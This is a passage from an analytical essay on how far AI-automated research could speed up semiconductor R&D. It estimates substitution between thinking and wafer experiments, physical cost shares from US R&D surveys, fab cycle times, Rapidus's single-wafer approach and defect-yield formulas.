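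If we take this comparison at face value, it puts a limit on ρ. With the American companies as the baseline and α at 0.3, a company with a quarter of the experiments has a quarter of the ceiling. At a ρ of −1, the ceiling falls from 3.3 to 0.83, so the Japanese companies could never have caught up, however much thinking they did. Since the two groups performed about equally, ρ must have been above roughly −0.87. At a ρ of −0.4, the Japanese companies would have needed 2.6 times as much thinking as the Americans, and under the mild formula 1.8 times as much.

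The comparison probably makes replacing experiments with thinking look easier than it was. American development teams handed a process to the factory when its yield was about 80%. Japanese teams handed it over at around 25%, sometimes 10%, and factory engineers raised the yield from there. Some of the missing experiments must have happened later, on the production line. Chip processes also had far fewer steps then.

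How far thinking can replace experiments may also depend on how ambitious a project is. *How the Incumbent Can Win* (Iansiti, 2000) studied projects that introduced major new generations of process technology. When companies took a revolutionary approach, improvement was associated with research experience and the capacity to run many experiments in parallel. When they took an evolutionary approach, it was associated with project experience and a short minimum time per round of experiments. Since money buys parallel capacity more easily than shorter rounds, gradual improvement of an existing process may be harder to speed up than a radical change.

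### Epoch AI's argument

The debate over whether experiments limit automated research has mostly been about AI software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a model in which only cognitive labor drives progress, but cautions that experiments probably matter too. If better software doesn't make those experiments much cheaper, the model overstates the case for runaway progress.

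Forethought quotes a more exact version from another Epoch AI post. If thinking and experiments are complements, meaning σ is below 1, software progress can accelerate only until experiments run short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research but thought complements were common in the rest of the economy. Using Oberfield and Raval's value of 0.7 as an example, it argued that runaway progress would die down before software became ten times more efficient.

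This argument about software also applies, with little change, to experiments on wafers. The worry is that researchers can improve their experiment plans only up to a point, while ideas keep getting harder to find, so each further improvement takes more experiments than the last.

Davidson wrote the Forethought note in reply to economists' estimates of ρ, which he had heard range from −1.2 to −0.15. With α at 0.5, those values give ceilings of about 2 to 100 times today's speed. He thinks most of these estimates are too low for AI research and that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. His reasons concern experiments on computers, and some are much weaker for experiments in a cleanroom.

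### Do Davidson's replies apply to wafers?

The objection that carries over most easily is that economists have mostly observed small changes in the mix of inputs, which are very weak evidence about the ceiling. With α at 0.3, doubling the thinking while keeping the wafers fixed raises research output by 62% if ρ is 0, by 59% if it is −0.4 and by 54% if it is −1. Telling these apart would take extremely good data, even though their ceilings differ enormously. But this is a reason to distrust high estimates as much as low ones.

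Davidson also notes that estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods. In 2003, the economist Chad Jones suggested that this is because a company that suddenly has more workers soon runs short of machines, but over time people invent production methods that make better use of the new mix of workers and machines. If so, ρ would be close to 0 in the long run, as in the mild formula.

Oberfield and Raval's figures weaken this reply because they already measure a long-run response. Places with high wages in 1990 nearly always still had them in 2000, so plants had many years to adapt. Oberfield and Raval's main estimate leaves out the invention of new techniques, and when they allow for it, σ lies somewhere between that estimate and 1. So Jones may be right about the direction, but a σ of 1 is only the mild formula, and it is unknown how close chip research would get to it.

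It also matters how quickly research can be reorganized to rely less on experiments. The Forethought note suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganize AI research within days or weeks. To use fewer wafers, chip researchers would need better simulators and instruments that extract more data from each wafer. They would have to calibrate the simulators on measured wafers and build and test the instruments. This work would itself use up scarce experiments and could easily take years.

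Davidson points out that, in an extreme case, a vast number of AIs could do the arithmetic of a computer experiment in their heads, so thinking can in principle replace computing completely. Etching a wafer, however, is too complex to compute from first principles, so somebody has to run the experiment and measure the result.

The argument that factory data show the effect of more workers, but not of smarter ones, seems stronger. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Chip research probably rewards ability too, since engineers can test only a tiny fraction of the possible machine settings. In West's data, higher research spending was associated with slower development, which West attributed partly to the meetings and interactions that large teams need.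 An estimate based on team size could therefore understate what better thinking would achieve.

Davidson expects AIs to think faster as well, but this helps much less when each result takes weeks or months to arrive.

The biggest difference between test wafers and computer experiments is that wafers don't get cheaper as the technology improves. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same computers. Thinking and experiments then grow together, so Epoch AI's assumption that one of them stays fixed no longer holds. Wafers, by contrast, have become harder to make with each generation. According to West, a process had about 50 steps in 1975 and 120 in 1995, and the cost of a memory factory rose from about $80 million in 1980 to $1 billion in 1995. If the price of a full experiment doubled with every node, a fixed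 budget would buy half as many each time, and the ceiling on research speed would also halve. AI would have to learn twice as much from each wafer to compensate.

Near-frontier experiments in AI have also become more expensive. Davidson writes that the number the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms have not improved more slowly. In chips, however, performance per dollar grew much more slowly in the decade after 2008 than before, although costlier experiments are only one possible reason. Better chips do make simulations cheaper, so Davidson's argument still holds for the part of chip research done on computers.

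AI labs may also be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments to large models, but this is uncertain. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and validate. The closest equivalent in chip research is a short loop, an experiment that runs only some of the manufacturing steps. It can answer many questions about those steps, but each step can affect the yield of others, so the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of steps. A film that looks perfect in a short loop could crack during a heating step two hundred steps later, and only a longer run would reveal it.

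Davidson gives the most weight to the argument that AI research has several routes to progress and only one has to work. Each route has its own ρ, and researchers will move to the one where thinking helps most. In chip research, the obvious candidate is architecture, which needs few wafers. Oberfield and Raval found a similar effect in manufacturing, where shifts between plants account for about a third of all substitution. But this argument applies only to a choice between kinds of research. Within process development, a new node needs lithography, etching, deposition and every other step to work on the same wafer, so one unsolved step can hold up all the others.

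More automation might also remove some of the bottlenecks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. In a chip factory, that would mean automating repairs, maintenance and the construction of new machines. The factory could then run more experiments, but a film would still take as long to grow.

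Finally, Davidson argues that a ceiling below 10 is implausible for AI research, because researchers with unlimited thinking could design far better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimize every part of the software. For process development, a ceiling of 10 doesn't seem obviously too low. In the earlier example of a step that takes ten learning cycles, an AI with instant thinking would have to finish in three cycles for a fivefold speedup and succeed at the first attempt for a tenfold one. With α at 0.3, a ceiling of 5 corresponds to a ρ of −0.75 and a ceiling of 10 to −0.52.

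### A range for chip research

For chip research as a whole, the evidence is compatible with any ρ from about −1 to 0. The lower end matches the lowest estimate for all US manufacturing, and West's comparison suggests that the true value is at least slightly higher. The upper end would mean that researchers had found ways to use abundant thinking as well as Jones expects. With α at 0.3, the ceiling would be about three times today's speed if ρ is −1, and there would be no ceiling if ρ is 0.

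Much of this width comes from treating different kinds of research as one. Process and tool development probably belong in the lower part, perhaps between −1 and −0.4, which gives ceilings of 3 to 20. Circuit and architecture design are probably close to 0 and might be above it. Davidson's range of −0.2 to 0 suits them better than it suits cleanroom work. These are judgments rather than estimates. A forecaster who needs a single range for the whole field could reasonably use the −0.43 to −0.25 for US research in general, which at least comes from research rather than production.

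The rest of the uncertainty comes from missing measurements. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even for AI, the debate rests on shakier data than most people realize. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and computing or, much more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. Chipmakers could ask the same questions about engineers and wafers. They should also ask how much more progress they would make with a hundred times as many engineers, because the answers for a doubling would barely depend on ρ.

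Research budgets offer a rougher test. If experiments become more expensive relative to engineers and chipmakers spend a growing share of their research money on experiments, σ is probably below 1. This evidence would be inconclusive, because new technology might have shifted spending toward experiments regardless of price. It would be better to compare companies that pay different prices for the same inputs, as Oberfield and Raval did with manufacturing plants.

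## How chip research money divides between people and physical inputs

The physical share, α, is easier to measure than the substitution parameter, ρ, because companies record their research spending. Davidson assumed 30%, based on research in general. A US government survey gives higher figures for chips in 2021, when costs other than labor were 34% of research spending at semiconductor companies and 42.5% at the companies that make their machines. If ρ is −0.4, these shares limit research to about 14 times today's speed at semiconductor companies and 8.5 times at the machine makers, compared with 20 times with Davidson's 30%. Both survey shares probably leave out some physical inputs.

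### What companies report

*U.S. Business R&D in Semiconductor-Related Industries* (Moris and Rhodes, 2024) reports 2021 results from a survey that the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US government agency, runs with the Census Bureau. Semiconductor manufacturers spent $47.4 billion on research and development in the United States, including $31.1 billion (66%) on labor. Makers of semiconductor machinery spent $5.3 billion, including $3.1 billion (just under 58%) on labor. The labor figures include salaries, benefits, stock and temporary staff. The labor share for US manufacturing as a whole was 63%, so by this measure chip research is fairly typical of manufacturing.

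The remaining costs are a mixture of physical inputs and other things. NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* gives a finer breakdown for 2022, from which we can calculate these shares:

| Research cost, 2022 | Semiconductors | Semiconductor machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 63.6% | 57.0% |
| Materials and supplies | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| Depreciation | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| Leases and equipment too minor to depreciate | 1.3% | 1.8% |
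| Royalties and purchased services | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Other | 18.5% | 20.7% |

Depreciation (the yearly charge for machines and buildings that last for several years), materials, leases and minor equipment together made up 16% of research cost in semiconductors and 21% in machinery. The largest item after labor is "other", and the table doesn't list what companies include in it. The physical share in semiconductors could therefore be anywhere from 16%, if "other" contains no physical inputs, to 35%, if it consists entirely of them. With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling is 92 times today's speed at a 16% share and 14 times at 35%.

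Some of the depreciation also has little to do with experiments. Software made up 15% of semiconductor companies' investment in long-lived research assets in 2021, according to NCSES's *R&D Performance and Funding Sources*. Companies also depreciate the computers that run their simulations. Computing that replaces an engineer's thinking belongs with cognitive labor in the formulas, even though an accountant would list it as equipment.

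A growing non-labor share would suggest a negative ρ if experiments were becoming more expensive relative to engineers. Between 2021 and 2022, the share rose from 34.3% to 36.4% in semiconductors and from 42.5% to 43.0% in machinery. One year's change is weak evidence, since companies may have changed their projects or bookkeeping, and the survey has no price index for experiments.

Comparing the labor share over a longer period would be difficult. According to NCSES, some companies revised their reporting in 2023 and removed spending that did not meet the survey's definition of research. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD)*, the survey ended after the 2024 survey year and another survey now collects the data. If automation changes the labor share in the next few years, economists will have to separate its effect from the effects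 of these changes.

### Designers, manufacturers and toolmakers

NCSES assigns each company to the industry in which it does most of its US research. The published figures for semiconductors do not separate companies that only design chips from those that manufacture them. The industry average may therefore combine engineers who work almost entirely at computers with engineers who need a steady supply of test wafers.

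These cost figures also cover only research in the United States, so they leave out what TSMC does in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands and imec in Belgium. But other industries in the 2022 data can serve as rough stand-ins for different kinds of chip research:

| Industry, 2022 | Labor | Materials, equipment, leases and depreciation | All other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software publishers | 80% | 5% | 14% |
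| Semiconductors | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| Nanotechnology research services | 63% | 16% | 20% |
| Semiconductor machinery | 57% | 21% | 22% |

A chip designer such as NVIDIA probably falls between software publishers and the semiconductor average. Its engineers mostly write code and run simulations, like those at a software company, but they also need emulators, masks and first chips.

Intel both designs and manufactures chips. DIGITIMES's *TechInsights* (2024), a news report on an industry analysis, puts Intel's 2023 research spending at $16.0 billion, about 16% of the world total for semiconductors. That sum covers circuit design as well as manufacturing processes, so even an exact split between labor and other costs would not show how much of process development spending goes to physical inputs.

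The machinery row is the closest match for ASML. Nanotechnology research services resemble imec's work, but the entire US industry spent only $282 million in 2022, and a company can study nanotechnology without owning a chip factory. Imec probably spends a larger share on physical inputs than these companies do, because it has a large cleanroom full of industrial machines.

Labor's share of research spending can also vary widely with the kind of work within the semiconductor industry. In NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company*, labor made up 81% of the $3.4 billion of research that semiconductor companies did with other organizations' money in 2023. The table doesn't describe the projects, but they used less equipment and material, relative to labor, than the industry's research as a whole.

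The average non-labor share of 34% could combine very different shares for design and other research. Suppose that half of the $47.4 billion in 2021 paid for design, with a non-labor share of 20%, as at software publishers. The other half would then need a non-labor share of about 49%. At a ρ of −0.4, the ceiling would be 56 times today's speed for design and 6 times for the rest. The gap is probably larger, because design likely has a higher ρ.

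The assumption that design accounts for half of chip research spending is a guess. Data on where companies do their research support it slightly. Semiconductor companies did 51% of their self-funded US research in California, where NVIDIA and AMD have their headquarters, and 15% in Oregon, where Intel develops its manufacturing processes. But companies in California also work on manufacturing, so the state's share doesn't measure design's share.

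The figures are least informative about research on materials that chipmakers may adopt in ten years or more. Development, the stage closest to a finished product or process, accounted for 90% of semiconductor research spending in 2021, so the share spent on physical inputs could be very different in long-range materials research without changing the average much.

### Hands-on work

Part of the labor cost is for work that an AI system cannot do by thinking. The survey counts a technician's pay as labor, even though repairing a vacuum pump or loading wafers into a machine is a physical input.

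Counting technicians' pay as a physical input makes only a modest difference for semiconductor companies, where technicians made up about 11% of research staff in 2021, compared with 43% at machinery companies. The survey doesn't report technicians' pay separately. If they earned half as much as their colleagues, this change would raise the physical share of research spending from 34% to 38% in semiconductors and from 42.5% to 58% in machinery. The ceiling on the speed of machinery research would fall from 8.5 times today's speed to about 4 times.

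This calculation could err in either direction. Technicians also diagnose faults and plan their work, which AI might do for them, while many engineers whose title is researcher spend part of their time in the cleanroom. To separate hands-on work from the rest, companies would have to record how people spend their hours rather than their job titles. Even so, toolmakers clearly depend on hands-on work more than one would estimate from their non-labor costs.

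### Machines and production wafers

Research accounts include depreciation on machines but not the purchase price. When a company's investment is growing, depreciation is lower than its current spending on equipment. In 2022, semiconductor companies recorded $2.8 billion of depreciation on research assets but spent $5.0 billion on new ones, according to NCSES. For machinery companies, the figures were $400 million and $581 million. More than half of the $5.0 billion is an estimate for companies that did not supply the information.

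If we replace depreciation with this capital spending, the non-labor share in 2022 rises from 36% to 39% in semiconductors and from 43% to 45% in machinery. Depreciation is usually the better measure of what a year's research uses up, because a machine bought this year will also serve later projects. Capital spending better reflects the cost of expanding, because a company that wanted to double its experimental capacity would have to buy new machines at current prices, even if its accounts valued the old ones at almost nothing.

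A larger omission may be what companies learn on their production lines. Semiconductor companies invested $32.0 billion in capital assets in the United States in 2021, and only 16% of it was for research. The other $27 billion went mostly to assets for making and selling products, but engineers also use production wafers to find defects and raise the yield. The Japanese companies in West's comparison left much of this work to the factory. Accountants may record such work as production, and an older official definition of development explicitly excluded production, quality control and routine testing.

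Nobody knows what fraction of the $27 billion in production spending to count. Counting a tenth would raise the physical share in semiconductors from 34% to 38%. But the calculation should also include the pay of the engineers who study the production wafers, which would bring the share back down.

The cost breakdown also leaves out research that a company buys from someone else, because it covers only research that companies perform themselves. If a chipmaker pays imec to run an experiment, the wafers and machine time do not appear among the chipmaker's own costs. The same is true when a designer pays for TSMC's process development through the price of finished wafers. A designer's accounts can therefore show a low physical share even though its products depend heavily on physical research.

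### What experiments and equipment cost

The $31.1 billion of labor costs in 2021 comes to about $335,000 for each of the 93,000 people on the research staff, a figure to compare with the prices of physical inputs. This slightly overstates pay, because the total includes some temporary workers who may not be in the headcount.

| Physical input | Price | Equivalent in research labor |
|---|---|---|
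| One test of an etching recipe | more than $1,000 | less than one person's working day |
| Mask set for a 2-nanometer chip | more than $30 million | about 90 people for a year |
| Ordinary EUV machine | €170 million to €200 million | more than 500 people for a year |
| High NA EUV machine | about €350 million | more than 1,000 people for a year |

Kanarik and colleagues give the price of an etching test, Krishna and colleagues give the price of a mask set, and heise online gives the prices of the lithography machines. A machine lasts for years, so its price is spread over many experiments. A High NA machine written off evenly over seven years would cost a laboratory about €50 million a year, as much as the pay of roughly 150 researchers. The laboratory would also need other machines, materials and technicians to make a working chip.

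These prices suggest that money limits some experiments much more than others. A laboratory could run another thousand etching tests for a little over $1 million, about what it pays three researchers in a year. If AI produced a thousand good ideas for etching recipes, the cost of testing them would be a minor obstacle, but limited machine time might be a larger one.

Experiments that need new masks or machines are harder to run in large numbers. Ten more mask sets would cost more than $300 million, and a single High NA machine costs between 2% and 3% of Intel's annual research budget. The machine's sale price equals about 7% of ASML's annual research spending. A prototype may cost more or less than that to build, but a toolmaker cannot try hundreds of complete machines the way an etching engineer tries hundreds of recipes.

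### The ceiling with measured shares

With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling is α^(−2.5). The non-labor shares for 2021 give 0.343^(−2.5), or about 14, for semiconductors and 0.425^(−2.5), or about 8.5, for machinery. The next table compares them with the other ways of counting physical inputs:

| What counts as physical | Semiconductors: share and ceiling | Machinery: share and ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Only materials, equipment, leases and depreciation, 2022 | 16%, 92 times today's speed | 21%, 48 times |
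| All non-labor costs, 2021 | 34%, 14 times | 42.5%, 8.5 times |
| All non-labor costs, 2022 | 36%, 12 times | 43%, 8 times |
| Non-labor costs with capital spending in place of depreciation, 2022 | 39%, 10 times | 45%, 7 times |
| Non-labor costs plus technicians' pay, 2021 | 38%, 11 times | 58%, 4 times |

The first row is probably too optimistic, because it counts nothing in the "other" category as physical and leaves out hands-on work. A physical share of 34% to 40% seems reasonable for the whole semiconductor industry, and 45% to 60% for toolmakers. For process development alone, the share could easily be near 50%.

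Under the mild formula, none of these shares reaches the 81% that would stop the chip technology feedback loop from accelerating. Even the 58% for machinery leaves returns of 2.2.

Under the strict formula, the higher shares make acceleration end earlier. At a ρ of −0.4 and a physical share of 34%, it stops when cognitive labor reaches about 180 times today's level and research is 8.5 times faster. At 42.5%, it stops when cognitive labor is 77 times today's level and research is 5 times faster. With Davidson's 30% share, it stopped when cognitive labor was about 300 times today's level and research was about 12 times faster.

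The value of ρ still matters more than the choice between these shares. With a physical share of 34%, the ceiling is 3 when ρ is −1, 14 when ρ is −0.4, and about 210 when ρ is −0.2. Better accounting would narrow the range of forecasts only slightly while ρ remains unknown.

These ceilings apply if physical inputs stay fixed, which is a stricter limit than a fixed budget. If AI made thinking almost free, semiconductor companies could spend the two thirds of their research money that now goes to labor on wafers and machines instead. At today's prices, they could buy 2.9 times as many physical inputs (1/0.343). Since the ceiling is proportional to physical inputs, it would rise from 14 to about 42 times today's speed. For machinery companies, it would rise from 8.5 to 20 times.

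A high labor share means that AI can take over much of the work. It also means that automation would free a great deal of money for experiments, which may be the most important consequence of the survey data for a forecaster. The gain would be smaller if AI remained expensive, if suppliers could not deliver the extra machines, or if every laboratory tried to buy them at once and drove up prices.

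### When a cost share is too low

A cost share is a good estimate of α only if a company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the price in its accounts. Research managers often cannot do this with wafers, because a development line can process only so many at a time and managers have to decide whose experiments go first. Another place in the queue might be worth far more to them than the materials and depreciation charged for it.

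Suppose physical inputs make up 34% of recorded costs but are worth twice their recorded price to the researchers. Out of every $100 of spending, the physical inputs would be worth $68 and the labor $66, so the true physical share would be about 51%. At a ρ of −0.4, the ceiling would fall from 14 to between 5 and 6. Old equipment can also make the recorded physical share too low, because a machine the company has fully written off adds nothing to recorded costs, even if every experiment depends on it.

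A cheap input can also be impossible to replace. If ρ were −4 (an elasticity of substitution of 0.2), an input with a cost share of only 5% would limit research to about twice today's speed. If the elasticity were zero, the limit would be today's speed, whatever the input's cost share. For example, if every experiment required one wafer and one hour of analysis, a million free hours of analysis would not speed up research without more wafers, even if wafers were a tiny part of the budget.

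The cost share also describes only today's mix of inputs. Under the strict formula with a ρ of −0.4, the weight of physical inputs rises from 34% to 76% when cognitive labor increases a hundredfold. A laboratory that now spends most of its money on people could later depend mostly on physical inputs for further progress.

Today's spending could also overstate the physical share if researchers run experiments that better planning would make unnecessary, as the American chipmakers in West's study may have done. But the strict formula already includes this possibility through ρ, which describes how easily thinking can replace experiments, so lowering α for the same reason would count the effect twice.

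Cost shares are least informative about time spent waiting for physical experiments. Engineers' salaries count as labor even when they have nothing useful to do while a batch of wafers goes through the factory, so the delay can make research look more labor-intensive. Pharmaceutical companies depend on clinical trials that can take years, yet materials, equipment, leases and depreciation made up 16% of their research costs in 2022, the same share as in semiconductors.

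## How long a wafer experiment takes and what it can show

An experiment that runs through a whole advanced manufacturing process takes about three to four months, and for most of that time the wafers are waiting for machines. Faster thinking shortens only the work before and after the run. The result can also be hard to interpret, because yield varies from wafer to wafer for reasons unrelated to the experiment.

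### The steps of a learning cycle

At the start of a learning cycle, engineers decide what to change, such as the temperature at which a film grows, and which wafers will get the new setting. Wafers travel through a factory in lots, typically of 25. Engineers might process 12 wafers the old way and 13 the new way, and treat the whole lot identically at every other step.

An experiment that changes the pattern of a layer needs a new mask, but many experiments change only machine settings, so engineers can reuse the masks they have. *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, a Semiconductor Engineering article from before 5-nanometer production began, cites a survey in which mask makers expected to take nine and a half days to make and ship a mask for the 10- and 7-nanometer nodes. Writing the pattern with an electron beam takes up much of this time. A newer type of machine with 262,144 beams can write an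 optical mask in 10 hours instead of 30.

The wafers then go through the factory, and engineers inspect them for defects along the way. At the end, fine probes touch the contacts of each chip, or of small test circuits beside the chips, to test which ones work. This electrical test shows where a failure is but often not what caused it. To find the cause, engineers do failure analysis, in which they cut through the faulty spot on a few failed chips and look at it under an electron microscope. Then they decide what to try next.

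### Why wafers spend months in a factory

Factories measure their speed in days per mask layer, which covers the deposition, etching and cleaning that go with each layer as well as the lithography. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the average is 1 to 1.5 days and the best factories manage 0.8. The article gives these estimates for a whole process:

| Node | Mask layers | Days in the factory |
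|---|---|---|
| 28 nanometers | 40 to 50 | about 40 |
| 14 and 10 nanometers | 60 | about 60 |
| 7 nanometers | 80 to 85 | 80 to 85 |
| 5 nanometers, without EUV | 100 | about 100 |

EUV lithography has kept the number of layers down, because one EUV exposure can replace several exposures with older light. TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC* reports that TSMC's 5-nanometer process uses 81 masks. At the average speed, 81 layers take between 81 and 122 days. SemiAnalysis puts the actual time at about three months and says that the 3-nanometer process takes much longer. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the Japanese start-up Rapidus says 120 days is typical for 2 nanometers. Rapidus markets itself on speed, so it has a reason to make its competitors look slow, but the figure fits the trend toward longer times for newer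 processes.

Waiting accounts for most of this time. Robert Leachman, an engineering professor at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that a lithography machine may need only a minute per wafer, yet 45 minutes can pass before the lot moves on, because every wafer has to wait for the rest. The lot then joins a queue for the next machine. EmbeddedRelated points out that factories could easily avoid most of the waiting, but they choose to manage the delay rather than minimize it. Queues form because the machines are expensive and their owners keep them busy.

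FabTime (2018), a company that sells software for managing factory cycle times, gives a formula for the queue at a single machine:

total time ÷ processing time = 1 + [u / (1 − u)] × V

Here u is the fraction of time the machine is in use, and V measures how irregularly lots arrive and how much processing times vary. As u approaches 1, the waiting time grows without limit.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much time spare capacity would save. A reader commented under the Semiconductor Engineering article that factories often aim for a total time two to three times as long as it would be without waiting. If the ratio is 2.5 with machines in use 85% of the time, V is about 0.26. To process the same wafers with machines in use only 60% of the time, the factory would need about 42% more machines. The ratio would then fall to 1.4, and a process that took 80 days would take about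 45.

Buying extra machines can make a single experiment finish sooner if the owner leaves them partly idle instead of filling them with more wafers. Even in an empty factory, though, the experiment in this example would take 32 days.

### Priority lots and short loops

A factory can also give urgent wafers priority. FabTime lists research lots and the first chips of a new product among those that often get it. Most priority lots go to the front of the line at each machine. For a few, which FabTime calls hand carry lots, operators hold machines idle in advance so that the lot never waits. If lots ordinarily take two to three times as long as they would without waiting, a lot that ordinarily takes 80 days would finish in 27 to 40 days if it never waited. FabTime describes a factory that gave this treatment to the first lot of a critical product, which went from 14 days behind schedule to shipping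 early.

Giving some lots priority mostly shifts the waiting to other lots. With machines in use 85% of the time, giving priority to 10% of lots makes the others wait about 9% longer, and giving it to 25% makes them wait about 27% longer. FabTime recommends limiting ordinary priority lots to between 5% and 10% of the wafers in the factory, and hand carry lots to one or two at a time, because with more they start to delay each other. A few experiments on a large production line can therefore go much faster than normal, but the experiments on a development line can't all have priority, because almost every lot there is an experiment.

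Engineers can save more time with a short loop. At 1 to 1.5 days per layer, an experiment that covers ten layers takes 10 to 15 days, so engineers could run about eight in a row in the time one full run takes. But a short loop doesn't show how later steps affect the result.

### Experiments in a row and experiments side by side

Suppose one full learning cycle takes 110 days, of which 80 are processing. If everything in the other 30 days, including thinking, became instant, the cycle would be 110/80, or about 1.4, times faster. The real gain would be smaller, since probing chips and cutting samples also take time. If making a mask still took ten of those 30 days, the cycle would be only about 1.2 times faster.

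A problem that requires 20 such cycles in a row takes six years today. With an 80-day cycle, it would still take 1,600 days, or about 4.4 years.

When a lot takes 80 days to process, a year has time for only four or five rounds in which each experiment builds on the results of the one before. Running more experiments in parallel does little to change this. A line that starts one lot a day runs 365 experiments a year, but engineers have to design each new lot before they know how the last 80 turned out.

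Running variants side by side works well when engineers can list the options in advance. For example, they can test 20 possible temperatures in a single cycle and pick the best. It works much less well when each choice depends on the earlier ones. Suppose engineers have to make 20 such decisions in a row, each with five options. If they test five variants per cycle, they settle one decision at a time. Settling two decisions per cycle halves the number of cycles, but engineers have to test all 25 combinations in each, which is five times as many variants. Settling all 20 decisions in one cycle would take about 95 trillion variants.

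Here better reasoning can save time as well as wafers. If AI researchers could rule out three of the five options at each decision, 32 variants would cover every combination of the remaining options for five decisions. The sequence would then take four cycles instead of 20, or 320 days instead of 1,600. If they couldn't rule out any options, 25 variants would cover only two decisions, and the sequence would take ten cycles.

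So the 1.4-fold limit applies only if the number of cycles stays the same. How far that number could fall depends on how predictable the process is. Engineers can't include a variant for a problem nobody has anticipated, such as a film peeling off, and that kind of failure requires at least one more cycle.

### Rapidus and the single-wafer factory

Rapidus, a company with heavy backing from the Japanese government, is trying to shorten the processing itself. It wants to manufacture 2-nanometer chips in a new factory in Hokkaido, where every machine in the main part of the line handles one wafer at a time. In ordinary factories, some machines process wafers in batches, so wafers wait until a batch is full and then arrive at the next machine all at once.

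The idea is at least 25 years old. *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ishimaru, 2024), a presentation by a Rapidus executive, shows simulated cycle times from a 2000 paper. Replacing a mix of batch and single-wafer machines with only single-wafer machines cut the simulated time by 40%. Also reducing the lot from 25 wafers to 13 brought the total cut to 60%, because each wafer then waits for fewer others.

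Rapidus promises a similar improvement in practice. According to van Gerven, the company says it will cut production time from 120 days to 50, and to 15 for priority lots. If its process has about as many layers as TSMC's 5-nanometer process, 50 days would mean around 15 hours per layer, somewhat faster than the best factories in Semiconductor Engineering's article. Fifteen days would mean four and a half hours per layer, which leaves almost no time for wafers to wait between steps.

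If we keep the 30 days of other work from the earlier example, these times would have a large effect on a sequence of 20 cycles:

| Processing time | 20 cycles today | 20 cycles with nothing but processing | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 days | 6.0 years | 4.4 years | 1.4 times |
| 50 days | 4.4 years | 2.7 years | 1.6 times |
| 15 days | 2.5 years | 10 months | 3 times |

Automating the thinking between experiments speeds up research more in a fast factory, because thinking takes up a larger share of each experimental cycle there. A chipmaker with AI researchers would therefore have a stronger reason than chipmakers have today to pay for spare machines and single-wafer processing.

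Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* notes that single-wafer machines process fewer wafers in the same time, cost more to use, and could even lengthen cycles. Rapidus argues that the extra data makes up for this. In a press release on Design & Reuse, it says that processing wafers singly captures more data, which it can use to train AI models that improve production and yield. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* explains that engineers can adjust the process after each of the first wafers instead of after a whole batch.

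Rapidus's first lot entered the line on June 16, 2025, and the company had transistors with the expected electrical properties by July 10, according to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* (2025). Those dates are 24 days apart, though the article's text gives the interval as 12 days. A transistor test doesn't require all the wiring layers of a finished chip, so this was probably closer to a short loop than to a full run.

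Progress since then has been slower. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* reported that the company had not published a yield figure and had no committed high-volume customer. In November, 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Bloomberg's account from unnamed insiders, said that Rapidus had not yet made a working cell of SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. Its schedule had called for one by the summer. Rapidus declined to discuss its research but said that it was still aiming for mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). According to Faisal's *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (2026), Nikkei Asia reported in December that only standard chips would meet that date. High-end AI chips would follow in fiscal 2028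 or later, reportedly because customers' growing demands had slowed work on a more complex design kit.

The delay suggests that fast cycles are not enough, but it doesn't prove that they fail to speed up learning, because it is unclear whether Rapidus has reached its promised cycle times. Rapidus is also a new company with little manufacturing experience, and an established chipmaker might get more out of the same factory.

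The trouble with SRAM also shows how little an early experiment can reveal. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, writes that turning working transistors into working memory cells is considerably harder than making the transistors. Each cell consists of several transistors whose properties have to match closely, and an advanced processor can contain hundreds of millions of cells. For a chip with 200 million cells and no spares to have a 90% chance that every cell works, only about one cell in 1.9 billion can be bad. Real chips have some spare cells, which loosen this requirement, but a test of a few thousand transistors still couldn't show that a process meets it.

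### From defects to yield

Once a process can make working chips at all, most of the remaining experiments aim to raise the yield. The simplest formula for yield assumes that killer defects land on the wafer at random, independently of each other. A chip of area A then has A × D defects on average, where D is the defect density, and the chance that it has none is given by the Poisson distribution:

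yield = exp(−A × D)

With one defect per square centimeter, 37% of chips with an area of 1 cm² work. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 90% do. Large chips are much more sensitive:

| Chip area | D = 1 per cm² | D = 0.5 per cm² | D = 0.1 per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 4 cm² | 1.8% | 14% | 67% |
| 8 cm² | 0.03% | 1.8% | 45% |

The largest AI chips have an area of about 8 cm². A process that is good enough for a phone chip can therefore be useless for them, unless designers include spare circuits or sell partly defective chips as slower models.

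Real defects tend to cluster, for example when a scratch ruins several chips in a row. Clustering raises the yield for a given defect density, because more of the defects land on chips that were already broken. A common formula for yield with clustering is (1 + AD/c)^(−c), where a smaller c means stronger clustering. With c at 2 and an average of one defect per chip, the yield is 44%, compared with 37% under the Poisson formula. When c is very large, the two formulas give the same results.

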